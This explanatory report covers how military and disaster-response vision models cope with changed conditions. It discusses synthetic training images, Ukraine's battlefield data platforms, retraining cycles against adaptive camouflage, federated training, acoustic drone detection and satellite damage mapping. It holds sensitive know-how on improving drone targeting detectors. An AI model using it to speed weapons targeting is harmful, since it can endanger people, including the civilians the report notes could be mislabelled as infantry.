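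About a tenth of the generated pictures were visibly faulty. In some, the gun barrel was missing or enlarged, and in others two vehicles had merged, so the class label was attached to a vehicle that does not exist. Removing these pictures made no meaningful difference here. The team could inspect 1,080 pictures by eye, but this would be harder with a million.

The experiment did not include a useful comparison with a detector trained directly on the 75 real photographs used to train the adapters. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by TNO and the Swedish defence research agency FOI, reports that adding even a few real images to synthetic ones can improve a detector substantially. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether someone with 14 photographs of a new camouflage should use them to train the editing model,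 the detector or both.

Such models can also generate entire pictures instead of editing real photographs. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), also from TNO, describes fine-tuning an earlier FLUX model with LoRA on as few as eight photographs per class to generate pictures of 15 vehicle classes. The generated pictures raised mAP by up to 8 points at an IoU threshold of 0.50. This approach addresses a shortage of examples more than a change of conditions.

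### Turning colour pictures into infrared

A change of sensor is harder to imitate than a camouflage net. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn colour drone pictures into thermal infrared ones. A colour picture does not show which engines are warm or how long a road has been in the sun, so many different infrared pictures could match it. The model can only estimate the heat from patterns in its training data.

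The researchers trained the translation models and the basic infrared detector on three drone datasets. They then translated labelled colour pictures from two other datasets, Kust4K and VTUAV, into infrared and added them to the detector's training set. They tested the detector on real infrared pictures from those two datasets. Kust4K resembles the training data, but crews flew much lower for VTUAV, so its vehicles look larger.

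| Added to the detector's training set | Kust4K (mAP) | VTUAV (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour pictures | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| The same pictures in greyscale | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Artificial infrared, three versions of each picture | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| Greyscale and artificial infrared, one version | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Artificial infrared from the LoRA editing model | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| Real infrared | 67.5 | 52.3 |

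The synthetic infrared images were generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 with ControlNet, an added network that keeps the layout of the input picture. They helped on both datasets, but on Kust4K plain greyscale images produced nearly all of the gain. Much of the original problem was evidently the unfamiliar viewpoint, background and size of the vehicles, which any picture of the new place can show. Translation to infrared mattered more on VTUAV, where conditions had changed more. Generating images in the style of each of the three training datasets raised the score there to 40.6. Real infrared images still gave far better results than synthetic ones.

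This was easier than the camouflage test in one respect, because the researchers already had labelled colour pictures from the new setting. A force that has flown colour cameras over an area for months could use the method when it switches to night operations. The method would be of little use in a country where the force has no pictures.

The LoRA editing model lowered both scores by 4.5 points. It sometimes moved the vehicles, but the researchers reused the boxes from the colour pictures. A shift of a given distance matters more for small vehicles. If a vehicle 20 pixels wide moves sideways by 10 pixels, the IoU between its old and new boxes is 10/30, or 0.33, which is too low to count as a correct detection even at the most lenient threshold. For a vehicle 200 pixels wide, the same shift leaves an IoU of 190/210, or 0.90. TNO's camouflage pictures were close-ups with newly drawn boxes,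 so their success does not show that editing would work as well on small vehicles seen from the air.

### Synthetic seasons and weather

In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) studied cameras that watch for drones over cities, for example to protect an airport or a power station. They used a game engine to generate pictures from three-dimensional models of scenes, rather than editing photographs. They recreated 15 existing simulated flights with the same camera positions and drone paths, but in different seasons and with rain, fog, snow or falling leaves. This produced 55,187 labelled pictures.

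Because only the weather and season differed, the researchers could measure the effect of each condition. Snow raised the share of drones that standard detectors missed by 15.8 percentage points, and fog raised it by 12.7. False alarms barely increased. The weather was simulated, and real snow and fog may be easier or harder to see through.

Tests on real pictures gave mixed results. All the detectors had already trained on about 140,000 simulated and 7,800 real pictures. On one public dataset, adding the new pictures raised the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 by an average of 12.7 points for seven standard detectors. The share of missed drones hardly changed, so the gain came mainly from better-placed boxes and more useful confidence values. On a second dataset with many tiny drones, the average effect was about zero. A detector designed for cluttered backgrounds gained nothing on the first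 dataset and a little on the second.

None of this shows that the synthetic images help in bad weather, because the real test sets contain almost no visible rain, falling snow or fog. They do include summer and winter scenes, overcast skies and snow on the ground. Lenhard and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for recordings in real bad weather. TNO's camouflage test was small but more direct, because the real photographs showed the same kind of change as the synthetic images.

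### Randomising a simulator

All three studies added changes that the researchers had chosen in advance. Simulator randomisation, usually called domain randomisation, depends less on a correct forecast. The developer varies a simulator's settings so widely that, ideally, real conditions look like one more variation. If ξ stands for the settings, p(ξ) for the range from which a program draws them at random, and x_ξ for the resulting picture with label y, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all settings:

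min_θ E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [L(f_θ(x_ξ), y)]

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) showed in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that training on synthetic images could work even when the images were very unrealistic. They trained a network to locate simple blocks on a table while varying the lights, camera position, surrounding objects and surface patterns. Its average error was about 1.5 centimetres on real webcam pictures, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in the simulator. The network had trained on no real pictures of the task, though a table of blocks is much simpler than a battlefield.

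Image editing makes a particular change to a real photograph, so it keeps real textures and backgrounds and needs no three-dimensional model. A randomised simulator needs a model of every object, but it can vary the viewpoint and lighting freely, and its labels are exact because the program sets each object's position. *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026) describes a spectrum from unrealistic randomised pictures to photorealistic simulation.

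Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found variety more useful than realism for detectors trained on synthetic images. In TNO's work on foliage, by contrast, realistic leaves helped much more than black bars, but the leaves matched a change that the researchers knew was in the test. Variety is probably more useful than realism unless developers know which changes to expect.

### The need to foresee the change

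Someone had to prompt Qwen to add branches, nets or a particular pattern, and few developers would have thought to ask for zebra stripes before Russian forces painted them on trucks. Once the first photographs appear, an editing model could produce many more examples, possibly with an adapter trained on a dozen pictures. That would shorten the delay before retraining, but the enemy can then repaint the trucks. If a force can collect enough real pictures from the new setting, those will probably be better for training than synthetic ones.

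A randomised simulator might have prepared a detector for the stripes by accident. Tobin and colleagues gave their objects random colours, gradients and chequered patterns, so the network had to rely on shape. The same training would help less against a net that hides the shape, unless the designers had included nets. A detector that has learned to ignore paint also cannot use the red cross to recognise an ambulance.

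## Retraining drone AI in Ukraine

Developers in Ukraine can often film what has changed, whereas developers who generate training images in advance have to guess what will change. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that over 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, together recording many terabytes of footage every day. Developers have to label the new footage, retrain their models and get them back to the front before Russian forces change something else.

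### An opponent who reacts

An enemy who reacts to each retrained detector can keep the distribution shift going indefinitely if one side can always do better by changing. For example, an enemy might be able to disguise trucks with either paint or nets. A detector trained on painted trucks might find 80 percent of those and 40 percent of netted ones, and training it on netted trucks would swap the two figures. If developers first train it on painted trucks, the enemy uses nets, and when they retrain it on netted trucks, the enemy goes back to paint.

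A detector trained on both disguises could end this cycle. If it found 70 percent of targets in either disguise, the enemy would gain nothing by switching between them, but it can still invent a third. The main limit is cost, since paint is cheap, while hiding engine heat or rotor noise is much harder.

The war in Ukraine has produced many such changes, along with some that nobody planned.

| When | What changed | Effect on a model |
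|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Snow lay on the ground as the invasion began | Covariate shift; Maven's detection scores fell to 10–30 percent |
| 2022 | Russian jamming cut the links of American X2 drones | Lost video |
| Autumn 2022 | Russia began launching Shahed attack drones | New class |
| From 2024 | Drones guided through a fibre-optic cable spread along the front | No control signal for radio-based detectors to pick up |
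| By 2025 | Both sides set out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions | Concept shift or a new class |
| July 2026 | Russian forces painted trucks in bold stripes | Covariate shift |

Jamming made radio control of drones unreliable, so engineers replaced the radio link with a fibre-optic cable. Detectors that search for radio control signals cannot find these drones, but microphones still can. However, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) warn in *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* that an enemy could also imitate sounds. Most of these changes were probably aimed at human pilots and gunners as much as at AI, but they can still reduce a model's accuracy.

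One defence is to compare readings from several sensors, since a decoy tank may look right to a camera but have no warm engine. The Defence and Security Accelerator's *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025) is a British research call for systems that combine sensors to detect deception. The projects should run from May 2026 to December 2027. By then the decoys will have changed many times, so a method that depends on how one decoy looks would be of little use.

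### How often a model is out of date

Let T be the number of weeks between changes by the enemy, and R the number of weeks from a change until an updated model reaches the drones. The share of time for which the model is out of date is

share = min(1, R/T)

If the enemy changes every six weeks and retraining takes one week, the model is out of date a sixth of the time. If retraining takes six weeks, the model is always out of date, because each update arrives just as the enemy changes again. The table applies this to the truck detector, which finds 80 percent of trucks when up to date and 40 percent when out of date.

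| Time to retrain | Share of time out of date | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 79% |
| 1 week | 17% | 73% |
| 3 weeks | 50% | 60% |
| 6 weeks | 100% | 40% |

R covers the whole retraining loop, from noticing the change to delivering a tested model. Maven's team shortened its loop to about a day in Africa. *Developing drone technology for future warfare*, from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes a British system called ANVIL that lets soldiers adapt a drone's computer vision to new targets and conditions within 24 hours. Dstl gives no accuracy for models produced so quickly, and how much testing a force may skip to save time is disputed.

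The six-week figure has a weaker basis than its frequent use suggests. *Front line drone technology to fuel UK*, a UK government press release from June 2025, said that drone technology was evolving every six weeks on average. The release was praising Ukrainian drone design and did not measure how often Russian targets change their appearance. Changes in appearance also spread gradually. When the first striped trucks appear among thousands of plain ones, the old model still works on most of them, so the formula overstates the loss. It understates the loss if the enemy learns the update schedule and saves each new disguise for the day after an update.

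### Ukraine's battlefield data

Short retraining times require a steady supply of labelled images. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes the main source, Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million labelled battlefield frames. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system, and the ministry keeps adding new ones. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, Shaheds and reconnaissance drones. Companies use them to train two common kinds of drone software, one that steers the drone through the final stretch to a target the pilot has picked, and one that finds a target on its own after the drone enters an area.

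The ministry also used the data to train a detection system that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It says the system detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time, but gives no false-alarm rate or test method. The share of all targets detected is hard to measure because vehicles that both the software and the drone crews missed are not counted. The training set also contains only targets that somebody found, so the best-hidden vehicles are probably the rarest in it.

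A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on intercepting enemy drones. It holds colour and thermal images of aerial targets on software from Palantir, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes images from different weather, times of day and sensors. That variety should help a model more than the same number of images from one clear afternoon.

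Ukraine has gradually opened its data to allies. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported the defence minister's announcement on 12 March. In April the government promised German partners data from DELTA, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). On 25 September Britain became the first foreign partner to join Avengers Labs, Ukraine's platform for training drone AI. Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) reports that the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen firms to propose projects, especially for drones that must work without communications or satellite navigation. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* adds that more than 30 Ukrainian firms were already using the platform, and that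 soldiers were using three of the resulting products at the front.

Companies train their models in the platform's secure environment and cannot download the footage or transfer it elsewhere. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting. The delay adds to R. If the delay were four weeks and retraining took one, a model trained only on the platform's data would be out of date five sixths of the time against an enemy on a six-week cycle. This matters little to a British firm preparing for a future war, but a good deal to one that wants to sell drones for use in Ukraine now.

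In *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, says the system with more data and a better understanding of them will gain the advantage. Developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press were more cautious about the value of more data. One who builds drones for the National Guard under the name "Walrus" said the shortage was of clean, properly labelled data rather than raw footage, and that good labels matter far more than a good model.

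Russia says it now has a similar service, which gives drone developers processed video from combat. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, carried the defence ministry's statement about it in October 2026 in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). According to the ministry, more than 40 organisations have joined. In March, analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia lacked a unified system like DELTA and was trying to build one. If the new service works as described, Russian drones will also adapt faster, and Ukrainian forces will have to change their camouflage and decoys more often.

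### Continual learning and forgetting

A developer with 5 million old frames and 10,000 new ones could train a fresh model on everything, but that is slow. Fine-tuning the current model on the new frames is quick but can erase what it learned before. Each update lowers the loss on the new frames without accounting for the old ones, although the model uses the same weights for both. For example, a weight might have the value 1 after training on winter images, while the loss on summer images is lowest at 3. Fine-tuning on summer images pushes the weight towards 3, even if that makes the model worse at detecting tanks in snow. After a summer of such updates, the model may fail in December on scenes it handled well in March.

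Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the name for methods that train a model on new data while preserving its older skills. The simplest is replay, in which the developer keeps a store of old examples and mixes them into each round of training:

L(θ) = (1 − ρ) L_new(θ) + ρ L_old(θ)

Here ρ is the weight given to old examples. With ρ = 0.2, a batch of 100 frames might contain 80 new ones and 20 old ones from the store. The store can be small, since a sample of 50,000 frames is 1 percent of the Avengers dataset and could still include every season, sensor and type of target. Replay also helps against an enemy that adapts. If the model still recognises painted trucks after retraining on trucks under nets, the enemy gains less by going back to paint.

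Replaying old footage in training can do harm when its labels are wrong. If analysts labelled a group of inflatable tanks as real ones in 2023 and discovered the mistake a year later, replaying the frames with their old labels would keep training the model to make the same mistake. Someone has to correct or delete such frames, which takes scarce labelling time that is also needed for new footage.

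The other common method keeps no old images. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the old task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old training, and F_i is an estimate of its importance. To obtain F_i, the developer runs old examples through the model and measures how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the probability of the right answer, then squares this and takes the average. The number λ sets how strongly the penalty protects the old skill. The method is known as elastic weight consolidation, because the penalty acts like a set of springs of different strengths.

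For the weight with the old value 1, let the loss on the new images be (θ − 3)²/2. With λF = 9, the total is lowest at θ = (3 + 9)/(1 + 9) = 1.2, so an important weight moves only a tenth of the way to 3. With λF = 0.1, the total is lowest at 2.82, so an unimportant weight moves nine tenths of the way. The model therefore learns mostly through weights that the old task hardly used. This works for a few rounds, but as more weights become important to one season or another, fewer can change freely to learn new images. The importance estimates also become less reliable as the weights move away from their old values.

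The rules for the data partly determine which method a company can use. Inside Avengers Labs, it can replay as many Ukrainian frames as it likes, but a British firm that takes a trained model home and fine-tunes it on images of northern Norway has no Ukrainian frames to replay. The firm could still use the penalty if it had calculated the importance values on the platform and Ukraine let it export them.

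### Training without moving the footage

Federated training leaves footage where a unit recorded it. Each unit starts from the same model and trains a copy on its own labelled data. It then sends the new weights, without the images, to a server, which averages them:

θ_new = Σ_k (n_k / N) θ_k

Here θ_k are the weights from unit k, n_k is that unit's number of examples and N is the total across all units. A unit with 3,000 labelled frames therefore counts three times as much as one with 1,000. The server sends the average back to the units and the process repeats. At Avengers Labs, by contrast, the models go to a central store of data.

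Federated training at the front could use less bandwidth than sending video, because model weights can take up less space. A model with 31 million weights, the size of one in Vilhurin and colleagues' study, takes about 62 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it over a weak link of one megabit per second would take about eight minutes, while sending an hour of video recorded at five megabits per second would take five hours. But the unit also has to receive the averaged model, and training usually needs many rounds. After about 18 rounds of sending and receiving, the total traffic would match that of the hour of video.

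The method suits a unit that records many hours of useful footage, has a link that works now and then, and is forbidden or unable to send the footage itself. The unit also needs a computer powerful enough for training and people with time to label the footage. The method makes little sense for a platoon with 20 photographs of a new camouflage, because the photographs take up less space than one set of model weights. A unit jammed for a month cannot take part, though it can keep training its own copy of the model.

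If one unit fights in forest and another in a ruined city, their weights may differ so much that the average works poorly for both. An enemy who captures a computer could also send false weights that teach every unit's model to ignore a particular vehicle. The server can reject updates that differ sharply from the rest, but a valid update from the first unit to encounter a new disguise may differ just as sharply.

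### A new microphone and a new season

Vilhurin and colleagues give the best published measurements of how well a Ukrainian detector works in new conditions. They used recordings from Zvook, a Ukrainian company that detects aircraft with microphones. One type of microphone is mounted on communication towers, 10 to 40 metres up, and records Shaheds, jets, helicopters and propeller planes. The other is placed about a metre above the ground near the front, where it records small drones amid speech, music and machinery. The detector had to recognise small drones in nine-second clips.

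The smaller training set, which the team collected in field tests away from combat, had about 65,000 tower recordings but only 441 clips of small drones, all from the ground microphone. The team used winter recordings from both field tests and combat zones to choose among models. The final test used only spring recordings from combat zones, at locations new to the models. The F1 score in the table is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only if both are high.

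| Training method, each added to the one above | Winter F1 | Winter recall | Spring F1 | Spring recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground microphone only | 17.0 | 9.4 | 17.4 | 9.7 |
| Tower recordings | 91.4 | 84.1 | 49.8 | 34.6 |
| Averaging the weights of several saved versions | 96.2 | 92.7 | 59.7 | 45.3 |
| Mixing in background noise | 83.2 | 97.4 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Masking loud passages, and a layer that keeps frequencies apart | 96.1 | 96.4 | 77.8 | 67.1 |
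| The full training set | 97.7 | 97.3 | 77.1 | 67.0 |

The tower recordings helped a great deal even though they contain no small drones. By learning to tell helicopters from Shaheds, the model seems to have learned about engine and rotor sounds in general, which it could not have done from 441 clips alone.

To compare the effects of microphone and season, the researchers found each recording's ten nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation. For background noise, 96 to 98 percent of the neighbours came from the same type of microphone, compared with about 80 percent expected by chance. For background noise from the ground microphone, 94 to 99 percent came from the same season, compared with about 79 percent by chance. For aircraft and drone sounds, 71 to 75 percent came from the same season, which is close to chance. A drone apparently sounds much the same in winter and spring,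 but the noise around it changes about as distinctly with the season as with the microphone.

The fall in recall from 96 percent in winter to 67 percent in spring may not be due to season alone, because the spring recordings also came from new places and entirely from combat. A change of microphone type cannot have caused it, because every small-drone clip came from the ground microphone. The spring drones were not simply harder to hear either, since AST-Drone, a public model trained elsewhere, had a recall of 63 percent in winter and 64 percent in spring. The Ukrainian models probably fitted the winter conditions too closely, partly because the team had used the winter recordings to choose them.

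Mixing noise into the training clips improved the spring score more than any other step. The program added background sound from either microphone to each clip, at up to 30 percent of the mixture, and kept the clip's label. This raised the spring score by 15.9 points but lowered the winter score by 13 points. A developer who judged each step by the winter score alone would have rejected the step that helped most a few months later.

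By contrast, increasing the number of small-drone clips from 441 to 4,648 in the full training set made almost no difference. The spring score fell by 0.7 points in one version of the model and rose by 0.7 in another, which suppresses steady sounds such as wind. The extra clips came from the same kind of field tests as the others, so they added little information about the front. An ensemble of two models trained on the full set scored 82.2, the best result. For a platform that advertises millions of frames, the number of different places, seasons and backgrounds may be more informative than the total number of frames.

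### Ukrainian data and other wars

Governments and companies want Ukrainian data mainly because they expect to fight elsewhere. The case for the data is strongest for NATO members that border Russia, because they would face many of the same vehicles, drones and jammers in a similar climate. The footage also contains smoke, damage, real camouflage and camera shake, which test ranges rarely reproduce. Even where conditions differ, a model already trained to recognize tanks from a small drone should need fewer local examples. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of the footage.

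Models trained to recognize aerial targets will probably transfer best. A Shahed often appears against the sky in an interceptor's camera, and the sky varies less between countries than the ground does. Iran, which designed the Shahed, also uses it.

Much of the front in Ukraine runs through open fields and lines of trees, and a detector trained there may do badly in jungle, desert or high mountains, as Maven's detectors did when they were moved from the desert to the Philippines. The Avengers Labs target list includes no ships, so it offers little for a war in the Pacific, where the vehicles and aircraft would also be largely Chinese. Another opponent will also behave differently. Tasks differ even within Ukraine. A developer who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed at long range and tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres are different problems, each with its own training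 and evaluation.

A move to counter-insurgency would be the most dangerous change of mission. Near the Ukrainian front, most people in view are soldiers, and a model can score well by labelling nearly everyone "infantry". In a town full of civilians, the same model would label farmers and shoppers as infantry, which would make them targets. More front-line footage would not correct this, because it contains too few civilians to learn from.

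There is very little measured evidence of how well AI trained on Ukrainian data works outside Ukraine. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, from August 2026, announced a first pilot that uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables around a British defence site into sensors meant to detect protesters and hostile intruders. The soil, traffic and purpose differ greatly from those at the front, so results would be informative, but the government gave none. The *Joint Declaration of Intent* behind the partnership promises joint work on assurance and synthetic data, but is not legally binding.

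The acoustic study tested the opposite case, in which the model came from elsewhere. AST-Drone scored an F1 of 55.4 on the spring recordings, while the best single model that Vilhurin and colleagues trained on the small set with ordinary sound spectra scored 77.8. The models also differ in design, so not all of the gap is due to the data. Still, a model trained with the right method on a few hundred local clips beat a larger imported one, and an army that imports Ukrainian models may also find that a smaller model trained on local data performs better in its own theatre.

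A direct test would not be hard to run. A developer could train one copy of a model on Ukrainian frames and another on the same number of labelled frames from other sources, then fine-tune both on 0, 100 and 1,000 local images and score them on further local images. If the Ukrainian copy did as well with 100 local images as the other did with 1,000, the Ukrainian data would have saved the developer from labelling 900 local images. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invites suppliers to a suitable contest, which scores their drone vision models on a British military task in stages from September 2026 to early 2027. The notice does not mention Ukrainian data, but a firm with access to Avengers Labs could enter both copies. Results from a British exercise area would still be little guide to performance in the South China Sea, so a force would have to repeat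 the test for each theatre it plans for.

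## Mapping damaged buildings after disasters and war

Disaster relief provides some of the best public measurements of distribution shift, because researchers can publish satellite images of an earthquake or a fire without revealing military secrets. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, sponsored the largest early dataset, xBD. In 2019 it worked with Carnegie Mellon University on the dataset and on a public contest, the xView2 Challenge, in which contestants wrote software to find each building in a satellite image and grade its damage.

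### The dataset and its use in relief work

*xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of images from before and after 19 disasters, including floods, hurricanes, wildfires and earthquakes. Annotators outlined each building in the earlier image and graded it in the later one as undamaged, slightly damaged, badly damaged or destroyed. The dataset has about 425,000 buildings, because the often-quoted total of 850,736 outlines counts each building twice, once per image. Of the graded buildings, 76 percent are undamaged and 15 percent are badly damaged or destroyed.

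One scale covers every kind of disaster, but *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that it defines flood damage by a building's surroundings, so a house standing in water or mud counts as badly damaged even if its roof and walls look sound. A model can therefore score well on floods by detecting the water around buildings, which doesn't help it assess earthquake damage.

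According to DIU's *xView Challenge Series*, the contest drew more than 2,000 submissions, and the winners reached an "80% damage assessment success rate". Responders used the top models during the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020, the California wildfires of 2020 and several hurricanes. IKCEST's *How AI can actually be helpful in disaster response* (2023) reports that humanitarian teams also used xView2 in Türkiye and Syria after two earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people there in February 2023. Parametric Architecture's *How AI and Satellite Imagery Is Helping Disaster Response Efforts* adds that the users included a United Nations search-and-rescue group.

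Robinson, Gupta and colleagues (2023) report a damage assessment for AFAD, the Turkish disaster agency, in *Turkey Earthquake Report*. The satellite company Planet says DIU was one of the partners. The researchers estimated that 3,849 buildings in four cities were damaged or destroyed, based on images taken in the first three days. Marash was the worst-hit city, at 7.44 percent of buildings. These figures cover only damage visible from above. An earthquake can crush a ground floor and leave the roof intact, so the true share was probably higher.

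### Testing on a disaster left out of training

The 80 percent figure is weak evidence of how well a model would perform in a new disaster. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) notes that the official test images all come from events that also appear in the training set. A model can score higher on these images because it has already learned the roofs, soil and light of the same town.

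In a stricter test, the developer trains a model on all disasters but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each disaster in turn. *BRIGHT* (2025) reports such a test on 14 events, including the earthquake in Türkiye and the war in Ukraine. Each model receives an ordinary photograph from before the event and a radar image from after it, since radar works at night and through cloud. The score is intersection over union, computed pixel by pixel for each of four classes (background, intact building, damaged building and destroyed building) and averaged. The table gives results for ChangeMamba, the model that transferred best.

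| Event | Event in the training set | Event left out | One labelled image pair added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii wildfire, 2023 | 60.7 | 36.1 | 50.9 |
| Acapulco hurricane, 2023 | 47.0 | 28.5 | 39.0 |
| Türkiye earthquake, 2023 | 52.7 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
| War in Ukraine, 2022 | 47.4 | 35.8 | 37.0 |
| La Palma eruption, 2021 | 65.1 | 34.2 | 34.9 |
| Goma eruption, 2021 | 62.9 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| Average of all 14 | 51.4 | 39.4 | 43.2 |

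Leaving an event out lowered the score by an average of 12 points, though the comparison is approximate because the first column covers only a fifth of each event's images. The loss in usefulness may be larger, because a model that scored 96 on background and 60 on intact buildings but zero on both grades of damage would still average 39, about the same as the left-out result.

The type of disaster is a poor predictor of how much the score drops. Goma and La Palma were both volcanic eruptions, and each was in the training set when the other was left out, yet one score fell by 2.5 points and the other by 31. Even within one type of disaster, destroyed buildings produce different radar echoes from event to event, possibly because of building materials, street layout and the angle of the radar.

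*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop in a 2026 contest co-sponsored by the US Air Force's AI accelerator. Teams first competed on hidden images from events in the training data, then on images from two 2025 disasters that were not in it, a California wildfire and a Jamaican hurricane. The first-round winner's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 51.3 points to 6.9 in the second round, where the best score was 18.2. The two rounds' rankings had a correlation of only 0.35, so the first round would have been a poor guide for a relief agency choosing a model. Two events are too few for a precise estimate, and the sensor and season changed along with the place.

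The runner-up's developers saw the same pattern in their own validation. Their model scored 26.7 on an ordinary split of the data, but only 14.8 on events held out of training. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) describes EBD, a newer collection of 12 disasters that are not in xBD. Developers who have already trained on all of xBD can use EBD to run a similar check.

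### From natural disasters to war

In *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2024) applied four models from the winning xView2 entry to Mariupol, the Ukrainian city that Russian forces besieged in 2022. They worked from satellite images taken in July 2021 and August 2022 and graded 6,310 buildings in the most damaged part of the city, partly using United Nations damage maps.

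Several things changed at once. Shelling and fire damage buildings differently from wind or water, and the models did worst on moderate damage. The images came from another company's satellites and were taken 13 months apart, long enough for people to clear rubble or start repairs.

In an image taken at an angle, a roof appears shifted from the building's foundations by the building's height times the tangent of the angle from vertical. If one image is taken at 10 degrees and the next at 20 degrees in the same direction, the roof of a 27-metre apartment block moves by about 5 metres, or 10 pixels at the resolution used in Mariupol, while the roof of a 4-metre house moves by less than a metre. A model trained mostly on low houses may mistake a tall building's shift for damage. Risso and colleagues thickened the building outlines slightly to allow for the shift, which raised the score by one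 point.

The share of buildings hit also affects the F1 score, the measure in this study. If a share π of buildings is damaged, software that marks every building as damaged has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Labeling every building as damaged gives an F1 score of 39 on the xBD dataset, where 24 percent of buildings have some grade of damage. It gives 86 where three quarters of the buildings are damaged. In Mariupol, the smallest xView2 model, ResNet, scored 85 on damaged buildings without any local training, which alone would have suggested a successful transfer, but it scored only 42 on undamaged ones.

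With three grades of damage, ResNet averaged 38, little better than the 33 that Risso and colleagues give for random guessing. They then trained the models on three quarters of the area and tested them on the remaining quarter, rotating so that each quarter was the test area once. ResNet's average rose to 59, and its score on moderate damage rose from 31 to 72. The largest of the four models didn't improve, probably because it overfitted the small dataset. ResNet trained on Mariupol without xBD, the huge disaster dataset, averaged 56, so xBD added only three points once local labels were available. These results all come from one pair of images of one city, and the models might do worse in Kharkiv.

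A long war also adds classes that disaster datasets lack. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) presents a dataset with six classes of damage and construction, because new structures can appear between two images while the fighting continues. Annotators label only the areas that have changed, which reduces the work. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) describes a system that covers the whole country using repeated radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites. These images are free but much less detailed.

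### Aligning features

One common method of domain adaptation tries to make the old and new settings indistinguishable to the part of the network that grades damage. It needs labelled images of old disasters and unlabelled images of the new one:

1. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, its features.
2. A damage classifier learns to grade the old images from their features.
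3. A second classifier learns to tell from the features whether an image is old or new.
4. The training program adjusts the extractor so that the damage classifier does better and the second classifier does worse.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the second classifier can do little better than guess.

With φ for the extractor, c for the damage classifier and d for the second classifier, training solves

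min_{φ,c} max_d [L_damage(φ, c) − β L_domain(φ, d)]

where β sets how much weight alignment gets. Ideally, the extractor drops whatever identifies the place, such as the colour of the soil, and keeps the signs of damage.

It recovered almost none of the lost performance in the *BRIGHT* tests. The researchers used an older model, DeepLabV3+, which averaged 47.7 on familiar events and 35.6 on left-out ones. Three methods that use a second classifier of this kind changed the left-out average by between −0.2 and +0.5 points. A simpler method, which gives the old images the visual style of the new ones, added 0.7 points.

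Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, explain one reason for such failures. The images from any disaster are a mixture of damaged and undamaged buildings:

P(x) = π P_damaged(x) + (1 − π) P_undamaged(x)

Alignment matches the mixtures as a whole, and when π differs, it can do so only by matching some damaged buildings to undamaged ones. Suppose the alignment is perfect. The classifier then marks the same share a of buildings as damaged in both settings. Its error rate in each is at least the gap between a and the true share, so the two error rates satisfy

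e_old + e_new ≥ |π_old − π_new|

The share of damaged buildings differed widely between two of the fires that struck Los Angeles in January 2025. In the areas that Wang and colleagues studied, the Eaton Fire damaged 14 percent of buildings and the Palisades Fire damaged 65 percent. A perfectly aligned model that made no mistakes on Eaton would be wrong about at least half the buildings in Palisades. Alignment is imperfect in practice, so this limit is less strict, but it becomes stricter as alignment improves. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that in object detection, aligning whole images can also make objects harder to separate from their background.

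### Self-training on confident answers

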